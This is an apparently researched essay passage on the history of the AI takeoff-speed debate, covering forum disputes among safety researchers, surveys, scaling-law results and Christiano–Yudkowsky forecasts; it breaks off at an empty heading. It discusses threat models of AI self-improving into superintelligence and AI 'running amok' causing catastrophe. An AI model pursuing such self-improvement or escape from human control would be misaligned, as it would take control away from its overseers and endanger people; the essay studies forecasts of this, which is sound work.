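The fullest discussion of what had happened took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2020. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and a large part of it was concerned with AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, had just released an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel said he had found the classic arguments "quite convincing" when he first encountered them but now had a number of qualms. One was that they often relied on a massive jump in the abilities of a single system.

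Garfinkel said in the forum discussion that they had recorded the interview about a year before its release, so it was not a reaction to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced only a few weeks before the interview came out. He said during the recording that he had just started a doctorate that term, and Oxford's academic year begins in October, so autumn 2019 is perhaps more likely than summer. Both dates fall before OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020. His doubts were already public in 2018, when he gave a talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"

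In the forum discussion, a participant asked whether the community had deferred too much to a few people on AI risk. Garfinkel answered that something had gone wrong, but he wasn't sure what. As he remembered it, people in his part of the movement had thought a few years earlier that the risk was very high, that AGI would probably come soon, and that it would arrive suddenly. They debated whether it made sense to start a PhD in machine learning, because AGI might come before the student graduated. He warned that he might be exaggerating and that his experience might be unrepresentative.

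Garfinkel was nevertheless "pretty confident" that average views had really shifted over the previous three years, that is, since about 2017. People gave sudden progress and very early AGI lower probabilities, and they worried about a wider range of dangers. He considered the possibility that the community had simply followed the evidence, and didn't think it could be the whole explanation:

- Many of the arguments for continuous progress, including Christiano's, did not need recent evidence.
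- Some people had become more hopeful when they understood how machine learning differs from older, hand-programmed AI. But machine learning had already largely replaced the older approach by the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.
- He saw little new evidence that AGI was far off, beyond the fact that nobody had built it yet.

Part of the change Garfinkel described was that the community had come to think AGI was further away. People who treated GPT-3 as important evidence about AGI usually took it as a sign that AGI was closer. If scaling results had been driving opinion during those three years, this part of the change should have gone the other way.

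He suggested other causes, including too much deference to Bostrom's arguments and too little criticism of them in the years just after the book came out. Another participant had pointed out that people often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. If so, part of the shift may have been in how people perceived those members' views. He also thought many people with less pessimistic views had joined, but said he was still confused.

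Max Daniel replied that most of this didn't match his experience. He had begun talking to researchers in the area in mid-2016, and as far as he could remember, the main positions of 2020 already existed then and none was especially dominant. In summer 2017 he heard a lot of talk, including from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". He did not remember rapid takeoff being a particularly common view at an AI strategy event around the end of 2017.

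By Daniel's account, any large change had mostly happened before Christiano published his essay. He also thought Daniel Dewey's 2017 criticisms of MIRI's research must have grown out of earlier disagreements. This timing fits badly with the idea that researchers changed their minds because of machine learning results. The most prominent such result before summer 2017 was AlphaGo, and Yudkowsky had claimed it as evidence for a sudden takeoff.

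Daniel remembers that no view dominated in 2016, which is in some tension with his memory of people saying a year later that a single model had been replaced. Perhaps they meant the model the public associated with AI risk, or the one leading figures had held in 2014. The phrase "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" is also vague. The model certainly included a sudden takeoff, but someone could have rejected it because it pictured an AI with a single fixed goal.

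Daniel also denied that many people had changed their minds. Most people he knew who had a considered view on takeoff in 2017 still held roughly the same one in 2020. He thought the field had argued about the basic questions for years without resolving them, and he admitted that he had shared an office for months with people whose views he considered badly wrong without ever discussing those views. He thought the average view had shifted because younger people had joined the field. They tended to have a machine learning background and to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI, and a few had since become prominent. He named Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel himself.

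Shah, one of the researchers Daniel had named, replied that none of them had started out in machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems, Garfinkel was studying international relations, and Christiano, if Daniel was including him, had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen research based on machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought the alternative would achieve more. He said his own experience matched Garfinkel's more than Daniel's. For example, he had heard people say that there might not be time to finish a doctorate, and he wondered whether this was a difference between the Bay Area and Europe.

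Daniel accepted that he had overstated the effect and edited his comment, but he still thought more people with a machine-learning background were joining. He also noted that he had doubted MIRI's mathematical research even though his own training was in pure mathematics.

Most of Daniel's claim about newcomers is still consistent with Shah's correction, since Shah, Gleave and Garfinkel were recent arrivals whose views differed from MIRI's. But the correction changes the likely reason for their views. If they had absorbed those views from training in machine learning, the success of deep learning would have changed the field's opinion indirectly, by changing who joined it. On Shah's account, they judged MIRI's approach on its merits and then took up machine learning. His account is about their choice of research method, and it doesn't establish when any of them came to expect a slow takeoff,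 because a person can think MIRI's mathematics unhelpful and still expect a sudden one.

Geography may explain part of the remaining disagreement. MIRI was in Berkeley, so someone in the Bay Area would have met its views more often than someone in Oxford. In 2020, Garfinkel believed that the classic way of thinking about AI risk was more common outside the core of safety researchers than within it. When he raised problems with the classic arguments, the safety researchers he knew mostly didn't disagree. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected to any suggestion that nobody had noticed the problems until recently, since he had discussed several of them there himself. People who remembered a sudden change of opinion may have been remembering the wider movement adopting views that its specialists already held.

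### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Daniel's explanation is easier to assess with some invented numbers. Suppose that a community begins with 60 members, of whom 45 expect a fast takeoff and 15 a slow one. A quarter of them expect a slow takeoff. Five years later the share is 60%. Three quite different histories would produce that figure:

| What happened in between | Expect fast | Expect slow | Share expecting slow | People who changed their mind |
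|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 members switch from fast to slow | 24 | 36 | 60% | 21 |
| 90 people join, 75 of whom already expect slow | 60 | 90 | 60% | 0 |
| 35 members who expect fast stop taking part | 10 | 15 | 60% | 0 |

Polling the community once at the beginning and once at the end would not show whether people changed their minds or newcomers brought different views. That would require asking the same people twice, and nobody appears to have done this for takeoff. But AI safety grew quickly after 2014, so newcomers must have had a large effect on the average view unless they arrived with much the same mix of opinions as existing members.

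The community's views probably shifted because the reasons for joining had changed, not because researchers changed their minds. Participants in a LessWrong discussion some five years after *Superintelligence* appeared considered how people come to study AI risk. Those who find the first few arguments unconvincing usually lose interest, so those who remain tend to have been persuaded. If the usual argument relies on a sudden jump, people who doubt the jump will tend to drop out early. Once Christiano and others had explained why AI could be dangerous without one, people with those doubts had a reason to stay. The community would then contain more people who expected a slow takeoff, although they might have expected one all along.

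Who counts as a member of the community can also change. A reader of Adamczewski's paper pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI. By 2019, the community had come to count them as members. Economists who expected AI to transform the economy gradually may have become members in the same way.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion went further, arguing that newcomers would have used the old arguments too if they had been sound, so the shift to newer arguments was evidence that the old ones hadn't been convincing. This is partly right, since newcomers read Bostrom and could have repeated his arguments. But people also write about what is new to them, and a researcher who accepts an old argument has little reason to publish it again.

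Garfinkel is the clearest case of a named researcher who changed his mind, and he had stopped finding the classic arguments compelling before the scaling laws appeared. Several of Christiano's readers reported smaller changes. The MIRI researchers had not changed their views, and in 2020 Richard Ngo moved slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The other evidence comes from people describing how their friends' views changed, and Garfinkel and Daniel gave different accounts of their friends.

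### What surveys can add

No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers about takeoff before 2020. The early surveys approached other groups. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* mentions one from 2012 to 2014, in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom approached 550 people with varying claims to AI expertise. In 2016, Grace and colleagues approached 1,634 researchers. Both sets of responses may have been biased, because people who thought the subject silly were less likely to reply.

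Müller and Bostrom asked how soon machines would go from human level to far beyond it, and so did Grace and colleagues, who repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. Even if they had asked safety researchers, the answers would have revealed little about the shift, because Martin had shown that the two sides largely agreed about what happens after AI reaches human level. To separate the two sides, researchers would have to ask how much the world will already have changed by then. Forecasts from forecasting websites can't be attributed to safety researchers, since anyone can join.

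*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was the first large survey of AI safety and governance researchers. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers at MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and several other organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and divide their probability among five ways it could have happened and an "other" category.

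According to a LessWrong summary of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the average respondent considered all the scenarios about equally likely, although individuals often had strong preferences. The field was therefore divided in 2020 about how AI would go wrong, much as Daniel had described. But almost any kind of catastrophe could follow either a slow or a fast takeoff, so the answers don't show which one researchers expected. The survey also came after both the scaling laws and GPT-3, and without an earlier survey to compare it with, it can't show when views changed. Bensinger also surveyed researchers in 2021, but he asked how likely a catastrophe was.

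The most direct evidence comes from *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 interviews with safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 and published by the research organisation FAR AI. The interviewer defined a hard takeoff as one in which AI that can do AI research reaches superintelligence within months, days or even hours. Four interviewees thought this likely and one thought it unlikely. The others may have had opinions that the interviewer did not record, because the conversations covered different topics. Nobody from MIRI was available, and its researchers would probably have raised the number who thought a hard takeoff likely.

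Five answers are too few to represent a field, but they count slightly against the view that scaling laws had settled the matter in favour of a gradual takeoff. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the change to take between several months and a couple of years. The interviewer's definition counts a takeoff of months as "hard", but Christiano could accept a final stage that short as long as weaker AI had already transformed the economy.

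According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers still lacked data on which AI safety arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible.

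## When did the scaling evidence appear, and what did it show?

By Daniel's account the change of opinion was mostly over by 2018, and by Garfinkel's it was well under way before 2020. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020. Related results had been appearing for some time, though, and people inside the right laboratory could have seen the laws before the public did. The main publications came out in this order:

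- December 2017: Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported from the Chinese company Baidu that a neural network's error falls along a predictable curve as its training data grows.
- May 2018: OpenAI's blog post "AI and Compute" estimated that the computation behind the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012.
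- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training.
- January 2020: Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave formulas for a language model's loss.
- May 2020: Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.
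- October 2020: Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found similar curves for images, video and mathematics.
- March 2022: Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the 2020 advice on how large a model to train with a given amount of computation.

### The Baidu curves

Hestness and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they trained networks on slices of the same data, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model at each size. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

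In all four areas, error followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed power. For translation the power was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%. Across the tasks the power ranged from −0.07 to −0.35, so each doubling cut the error by 5% to 22%.

They also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. In machine translation, a design that cut the error by 10% would have helped as much as training on about 2.3 times as much data. This fits Christiano's view that new ideas usually bring the same kind of gain as more resources. But the team compared designs that already worked well, so the finding is little evidence about the kind of undiscovered design that people who expected a missing ingredient had in mind.

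The Baidu results appeared two months before Christiano and Grace published their arguments. Anyone in that debate could have cited them as evidence of smooth progress, but neither side's main premises depended on them.

### The formula for loss

Kaplan and colleagues studied language models, which read a passage and give a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model's loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 13.5% has a loss of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

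The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the computation used in training, usually called "compute". When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the results fitted this formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that they estimated from the data. To see what ten times the compute does:

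1. Replace C with 10C, so that the new loss is (C₀ / 10C)^0.050.
2. Take out the factor of ten. The new loss is 10^(−0.050) times the old one.
3. Since 10^(−0.050) is about 0.89, the loss falls by about 11%.

Every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.89, whatever the starting point, so the formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data, each as long as nothing else is in short supply.

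| What increases | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | About 1,000,000-fold |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | About 9,000-fold |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% | About 1,500-fold |

Lowering a loss of 2 by 11%, to about 1.78, raises the typical probability of the right token from about 14% to 17%. This is a modest gain from ten times the compute, but it held very reliably over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

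Because the exponent is small, any improvement in method has the same effect as a large increase in compute. By the formula, a new technique that cut the loss by 20% would do as much as 87 times the compute. The curve is therefore compatible with Soares's expectation that a new kind of system could leap ahead, provided somebody finds such a technique. The experiments gave some reason to doubt that it would come from rearranging a transformer, the type of network the team mainly used, because changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

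Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory to explain their formulas, so it was hard to know when to trust them. The trend also had to end somewhere, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The formulas began to contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. By their method of estimating compute, training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, so the model was large enough to test whether the trend was about to break.

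### GPT-3's eight models

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Brown and colleagues found that the bigger models had lower loss, as forecast, and that the earlier trend in loss continued over another two orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight departure, if any.

They then gave all eight models the same set of language tasks. In most of the tests, the model read a few worked examples of a task and then had to complete a new example, without any further training. On many tasks, scores rose steadily with model size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of these, trivia questions (TriviaQA) and choosing the best ending for a short passage (HellaSwag). The last column covers judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), where guessing gives about 50%.

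| Parameters | Trivia | Passage endings | Does the sentence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 33.5 | 52.3 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 43.1 | 48.4 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 51.3 | 46.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 62.9 | 56.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 67.3 | 49.5 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 71.3 | 60.6 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.9 |

Translation also improved steadily in all six directions OpenAI tested. But until the largest sizes, models did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On ANLI, a harder version of that task, every model except the largest scored about 33%, the same as guessing among three answers.

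Arithmetic improved most abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter model could add and subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, and it got less than 10% right on every other kind of arithmetic problem. The 175-billion-parameter model got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition, 94.2% on three-digit subtraction and about 25% on four-digit problems. It had probably not memorised the answers, because Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data, and its mistakes often involved failing to carry a one.

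It is harder to say whether this was a real jump in ability. OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, whereas each of the smaller models was only two or three times the size of the one before. A steep but continuous rise inside that gap would look the same as a jump. The scoring may also have exaggerated the change, because an answer with even one wrong digit got no credit. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 50% to 70% to 95% raises the share of fully correct answers from 6% to 24% to 81%.

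Either explanation would make the underlying progress smoother than the scores suggest, but neither would have helped anyone predict the scores. A researcher with only the seven smaller models would have had little reason to expect reliable three-digit subtraction from the next one. Size did not help with every task. No model could spell words backwards, and even the largest did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

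### Other kinds of data, and a correction

Henighan and colleagues added a floor, L∞, to the formula, making it L = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α. The floor is the loss that no model could remove, because the data are partly random. The rest shrinks as a power of compute, C. The exponent α was 0.10 to 0.19 for images, depending on their resolution and encoding, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics problems, compared with 0.048 for language. Tenfold more compute therefore removed about a third of the removable loss in mathematics but only about a tenth in language. Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate the floor for language, even with GPT-3's results.

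When they retrained image-generating models to classify photographs, the larger models kept getting better at classification, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. A small improvement in loss can therefore matter a good deal for a practical ability. In mathematics, by contrast, larger models did better on problems harder than those in their training data only to the extent that they also did better on familiar ones.

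In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. OpenAI followed their analysis when it designed GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, which was four times larger, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla consistently beat both Gopher and GPT-3.

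A better training recipe had therefore brought a clear but modest gain with no extra compute. It was far smaller than the gain some people expected from finding a missing ingredient, but researchers had overlooked it during two years of scaling work. The curves were smooth even though researchers did not yet know the best way to train these models.

Researchers became able to predict loss itself very reliably. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run.

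### From loss to takeoff

Four months before OpenAI published GPT-3's arithmetic scores, Kaplan and colleagues warned in the discussion of their results that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared loss to the economy, which can grow steadily without any indication of which inventions are behind the growth. People who took the scaling laws as evidence that abilities would also arrive smoothly were going further than Kaplan and colleagues had.

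The curves also plot loss against compute, while takeoff is about change over time. If compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the rate "AI and Compute" reported, the formula implies that loss falls 11% a year. A developer that suddenly used a thousand times as much compute would stay on the same curve but cut the loss by 29% at once.

GPT-3 was a small example of this. Its loss was almost exactly on trend for its compute, but it was about ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. The largest models had grown about elevenfold between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG in February 2020. GPT-3 added nearly another year's growth three months later, which put it eight or nine months ahead of the trend by Grace's way of measuring jumps. That figure is very rough because the trend is short, and it is far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for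 a substantial discontinuity.

Loss is even further removed from the economic effects in Christiano's definition. Davidson guessed that doing all human tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them. If the 2020 formula held that far, that increase in compute would cut the loss by 37%. But the formula doesn't link that fall in loss to an AI going from a fifth of human tasks to all of them, so Davidson had to estimate that part separately. Yudkowsky could accept the same curve and still expect nearly all the useful abilities to appear at its far end.

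The formula also leaves out recursive self-improvement. It gives the loss for a particular amount of compute, but not how quickly people or AI systems will obtain more compute or find ways to use it better. If AI systems sped up this work so much that effective compute grew tenfold every month, the loss would fall by 11% a month instead of 11% a year, along the same curve. A scaling law could therefore hold through either a slow or a fast takeoff.

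### Who could have seen the results earlier?

Some researchers knew about power laws well before 2020. Hestness and colleagues noted that a 2001 study of a billion-word text collection seemed to show one. They also cited a 2016 study in which Dario Amodei and colleagues found that a speech-recognition system's errors fell as a power of the amount of training data. Amodei later moved to OpenAI, where he guided the famous 2020 scaling-law project from start to finish.

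Anthropic, which Amodei and three of his co-authors on the 2020 scaling-law paper later helped to found, dates the work to 2019 and says the results were part of the reason for training GPT-3. Details in the paper support that date. The team trained its models on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit up to October 2018, so these experiments cannot have started before then. According to a footnote, a similar study from 2019 appeared after the team had finished its work. People close to the project could therefore have known the results several months before the paper came out in January 2020, but probably not much more than a year before.

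Paul Christiano was one of those people, as he worked at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. Kaplan and colleagues thanked him, Ajeya Cotra, and others for discussions and for comments on drafts, but didn't specify who had read a draft or when. Christiano and Cotra were both prominent in the takeoff debate, so at least some of its participants probably heard about the scaling laws early.

Private knowledge of the scaling laws cannot explain Christiano's essay, which he published in February 2018, about eight months before the last of the training data existed. He may have seen other unpublished results at OpenAI by then, and these might have led to his unexplained judgement that people could already build a "universal" AI at great expense. Private knowledge of the scaling laws could have influenced at most a few well-placed people in 2019, too late to cause the shift that Daniel remembered.

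### Scaling research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use scaling laws to plan training runs, but they do not fully understand why the laws hold or how loss translates into ability. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, wrote that no existing theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model. They proposed one for cases where data are scarce, based on how quickly the links between words weaken with distance and how much extra context helps predict the next word. It matched their experiments on two collections of text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, obtained scaling laws from artificial data without the power laws found in language, which are a common explanation for scaling laws. In October 2026, Enoch and Dohmatob, in *Exact Scaling Laws for a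 Random-Features Bigram Model*, still described explanations from first principles as limited even in simple settings. Others have looked for better measures than loss. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, pointed out that loss depends on the probability of the right token but ignores whether the model ranked a wrong one higher, which often decides what it writes. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that as models grow, some abilities improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. They trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from a model's loss and its earlier scores on the same tasks, with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

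## Did the scaling laws and GPT-3 move takeoff views, and in which direction?

OpenAI's 2020 results let researchers predict a language model's loss, but not how suddenly AI would transform the world. People who accepted the same curves drew different conclusions about takeoff. Christiano saw the curves as evidence for continuous progress, while Daniel Kokotajlo thought the GPT models pointed towards a fast takeoff. Others mainly decided that AGI would arrive sooner. Christiano was one of the few who gave a probability both before and after 2020.

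### Christiano before and after GPT-3

In "Takeoff speeds", published in February 2018, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30%, defining it as a one-year doubling of world output that comes before any four-year doubling. In late 2021, after the scaling laws, GPT-3 and the first AI coding assistants had appeared, he used the same definition in a LessWrong discussion and wrote that he was "at like 30%". Astral Codex Ten reported in 2022, after talking to him, that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

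| When | What Christiano was estimating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | One-year doubling before any four-year doubling | Around 30% |
| Late 2021 | The same | About 30% |
| Late 2021 | A more extreme takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky imagines | 10–20% |
| 2022 | Fast takeoff | About one third |
| Around the start of 2023 | Scaling up deep learning leads to transformation soon | 50%, up from 25% |

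If the 2020 results had persuaded Christiano to expect a slow takeoff, his 30% probability of a fast one should have fallen. Evidence twice as probable in a slow-takeoff world would have lowered it to about 18%. He may have had reasons to move the other way that cancelled this out. For example, in the 2021 discussion he described his threshold as faster than any historical precedent, and a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's check had found two apparent exceptions. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the prehistoric figures. But the simpler explanation is that he based his estimate on the arguments in his essay and scaling gave him little reason to revise it.

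The success of large models did change his view of when powerful AI will arrive and which method will produce it. Around the start of 2023, he wrote that he had doubled his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. Someone can hold that view while expecting either a slow or a fast takeoff.

### Other readings of GPT-3

In a LessWrong discussion around 2021, Kokotajlo said he thought machines would cross the human range of ability quickly if progress as they entered it resembled the progress across GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models had come out about a year apart, and each was much better than the one before.

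Part of each leap came from higher spending. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and nobody can multiply a budget by a hundred every year for long. If GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, two more hundredfold increases would raise the cost to $50 billion. This limits how many such leaps developers can make, but Kokotajlo's argument requires only a few.

Kokotajlo also argued from timelines. In 2021, AI had hardly any of the economic effects that a slow takeoff would bring before AGI, so either AGI was still a long way off or takeoff would be fast. He thought Christiano and Ajeya Cotra were inclined to conclude that AGI was a long way off. Kokotajlo already had independent reasons to expect AGI soon, so he concluded that takeoff would probably be fast. By this reasoning, evidence that AGI is closer should also make a fast takeoff seem more likely, unless it also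 shows AI's economic effects arriving early. GPT-3 made many people expect AGI sooner, as Garfinkel had noted in 2020, and it had earned very little money.

Kokotajlo did not think this evidence explained why other researchers had adopted Christiano's picture of AI risk. He suspected some optimism bias. More importantly, he thought Christiano had won "by default", because Christiano wrote detailed posts while Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios. Kokotajlo had considered writing a point-by-point reply to the 2018 essays and regretted not doing so.

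In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern looked back on GPT-3 two years after its release. He had argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) that simply training larger networks would produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. He now wrote that "the curves have not bent", and he treated forecasts of AGI by 2029 as realistic, though he thought a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would upset them. He gave no estimate of how long takeoff would last.

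He did expect abilities and products to arrive unevenly and abruptly. In his view, most people had seen image generators go almost overnight from making funny blobs to replacing hired illustrators, and he thought AI agents might do the same. His main mistake was predicting that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its effect supports his expectation of abrupt change. Gwern later described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient interface, yet it panicked the whole industry into following.

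He also recalled that many researchers first thought GPT-3 was a disappointing paper and a waste of money, and that within half a year others were saying they had predicted it all along. If he is right, researchers' later recollections of how GPT-3 changed their views may not be fully reliable.

GPT-3 moved Yudkowsky slightly towards Christiano on whether known methods would keep working, and further away from the older case for a gradual takeoff. In September 2021 he told Richard Ngo that the success of GPT-style models was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Dario Amodei had come nearest to predicting it. Yudkowsky thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's. He was still not convinced that the same design with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a human. He also thought GPT-3 had refuted Hanson, who expected AI to consist of many specialised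 tools, because a single model could now do a little of almost everything.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted about AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about AI progress over several days in September 2021. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful at each kind of work until it was contributing about as much as people. He estimated that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

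His evidence included recent deep learning, which he called an "absolutely stereotypical industry" that was scaling up in an increasingly predictable way. The early breakthroughs had been surprising, but new ideas increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size. For example, he thought an LSTM, an older type of language network, would be only about a factor of three behind a transformer if developers kept fixing its problems. The scaling results therefore supported a premise he had already defended in 2018, that no single missing insight separates weak AI from powerful AI.

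Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, considering how long an AI would take to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but disagreed about how long before. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve each year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so the two-year AI would come about 13 years earlier. Slower AIs would therefore have transformed the world long before anyone could build the two-hour one.

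Yudkowsky didn't believe in that smooth curve. He thought GPT-3 would never improve itself into a superintelligence, even if it had a billion times longer to think than other systems. Cotra, who took part in the discussion, suggested that both men expected the time an AI would need for this to go from infinite to finite, but that Yudkowsky expected it to be short as soon as it was finite, while Christiano expected it to start long and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. Scaling laws can't settle it because they leave out self-improvement.

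Yudkowsky also denied that a smooth fall in loss implies a smooth rise in ability or impact. He asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the change in quality that people felt. He considered GPT-3 nearly useless economically, like a self-driving car that can handle 99% of situations. Handling the last 1% might bring nearly all the value at once.

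Astral Codex Ten illustrated his view with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a better test score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Anyone who later finds the right measure will see the same rate of progress in both years.

The argument continued in the comments when MIRI published the conversation. Gwern wrote that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity (a measure derived from loss) on a standard test. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to know when people would land on the Moon, "not whether their brain sizes continued on a smooth trend". Another participant thought that smooth progress on such tests had so far come with sudden changes in what models could do, which nobody had predicted.

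Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast practical abilities too, if someone named them. He expected a model to make no progress on hard problems for a while and then improve, so he would track problems at many levels of difficulty and treat improvement on the easier ones as warning about the harder ones. One commenter defended him, noting that a failure to predict GPT-3's abilities would count against gradualists only if they had called those abilities unlikely. That is fair, but it also means that GPT-3 did little to confirm their view, since events they did not forecast are weak evidence for it.

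Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero was a bigger jump than he first thought. He initially put it about five years ahead of its competitors, then calculated its lead from Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength by results. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year, and DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for faster hardware and some exaggeration in the ratings, he settled on probably ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

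He attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind. He argued that AGI would be different because companies would by then be spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and no newcomer could outspend the others by so much. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the industry's research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

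### Two forecasts that people can now check

Christiano kept asking for bets, and Yudkowsky mostly declined because he didn't think his theory predicted much about the years before AGI. Christiano pointed out that someone who makes no forecasts can't claim that events have proved him right. But both men stated views on two subjects that later events have tested.

Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its revenue every year. Four doublings would bring that to less than $160 million around the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if nearly every programmer adopted it within two. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Code, a rival coding tool, had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion six months after its general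 release. Coding tools did become steadily more useful, as Christiano expected, but their revenue grew far faster than he had guessed.

They also disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Both solved five of the six problems but failed on the hardest. Christiano had thought an AI was even less likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold.

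The result was at least twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so the likelihood ratio is at least two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Applying a two-to-one ratio directly to takeoff would move someone at 30% for a fast takeoff to about 46%. That would be too large a change, because the question was about one contest and both men thought a gold medal unlikely. But Christiano had made his forecasts by extending trends in existing tests, and progress on both subjects was faster than he expected.

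### Did larger models gain abilities suddenly?

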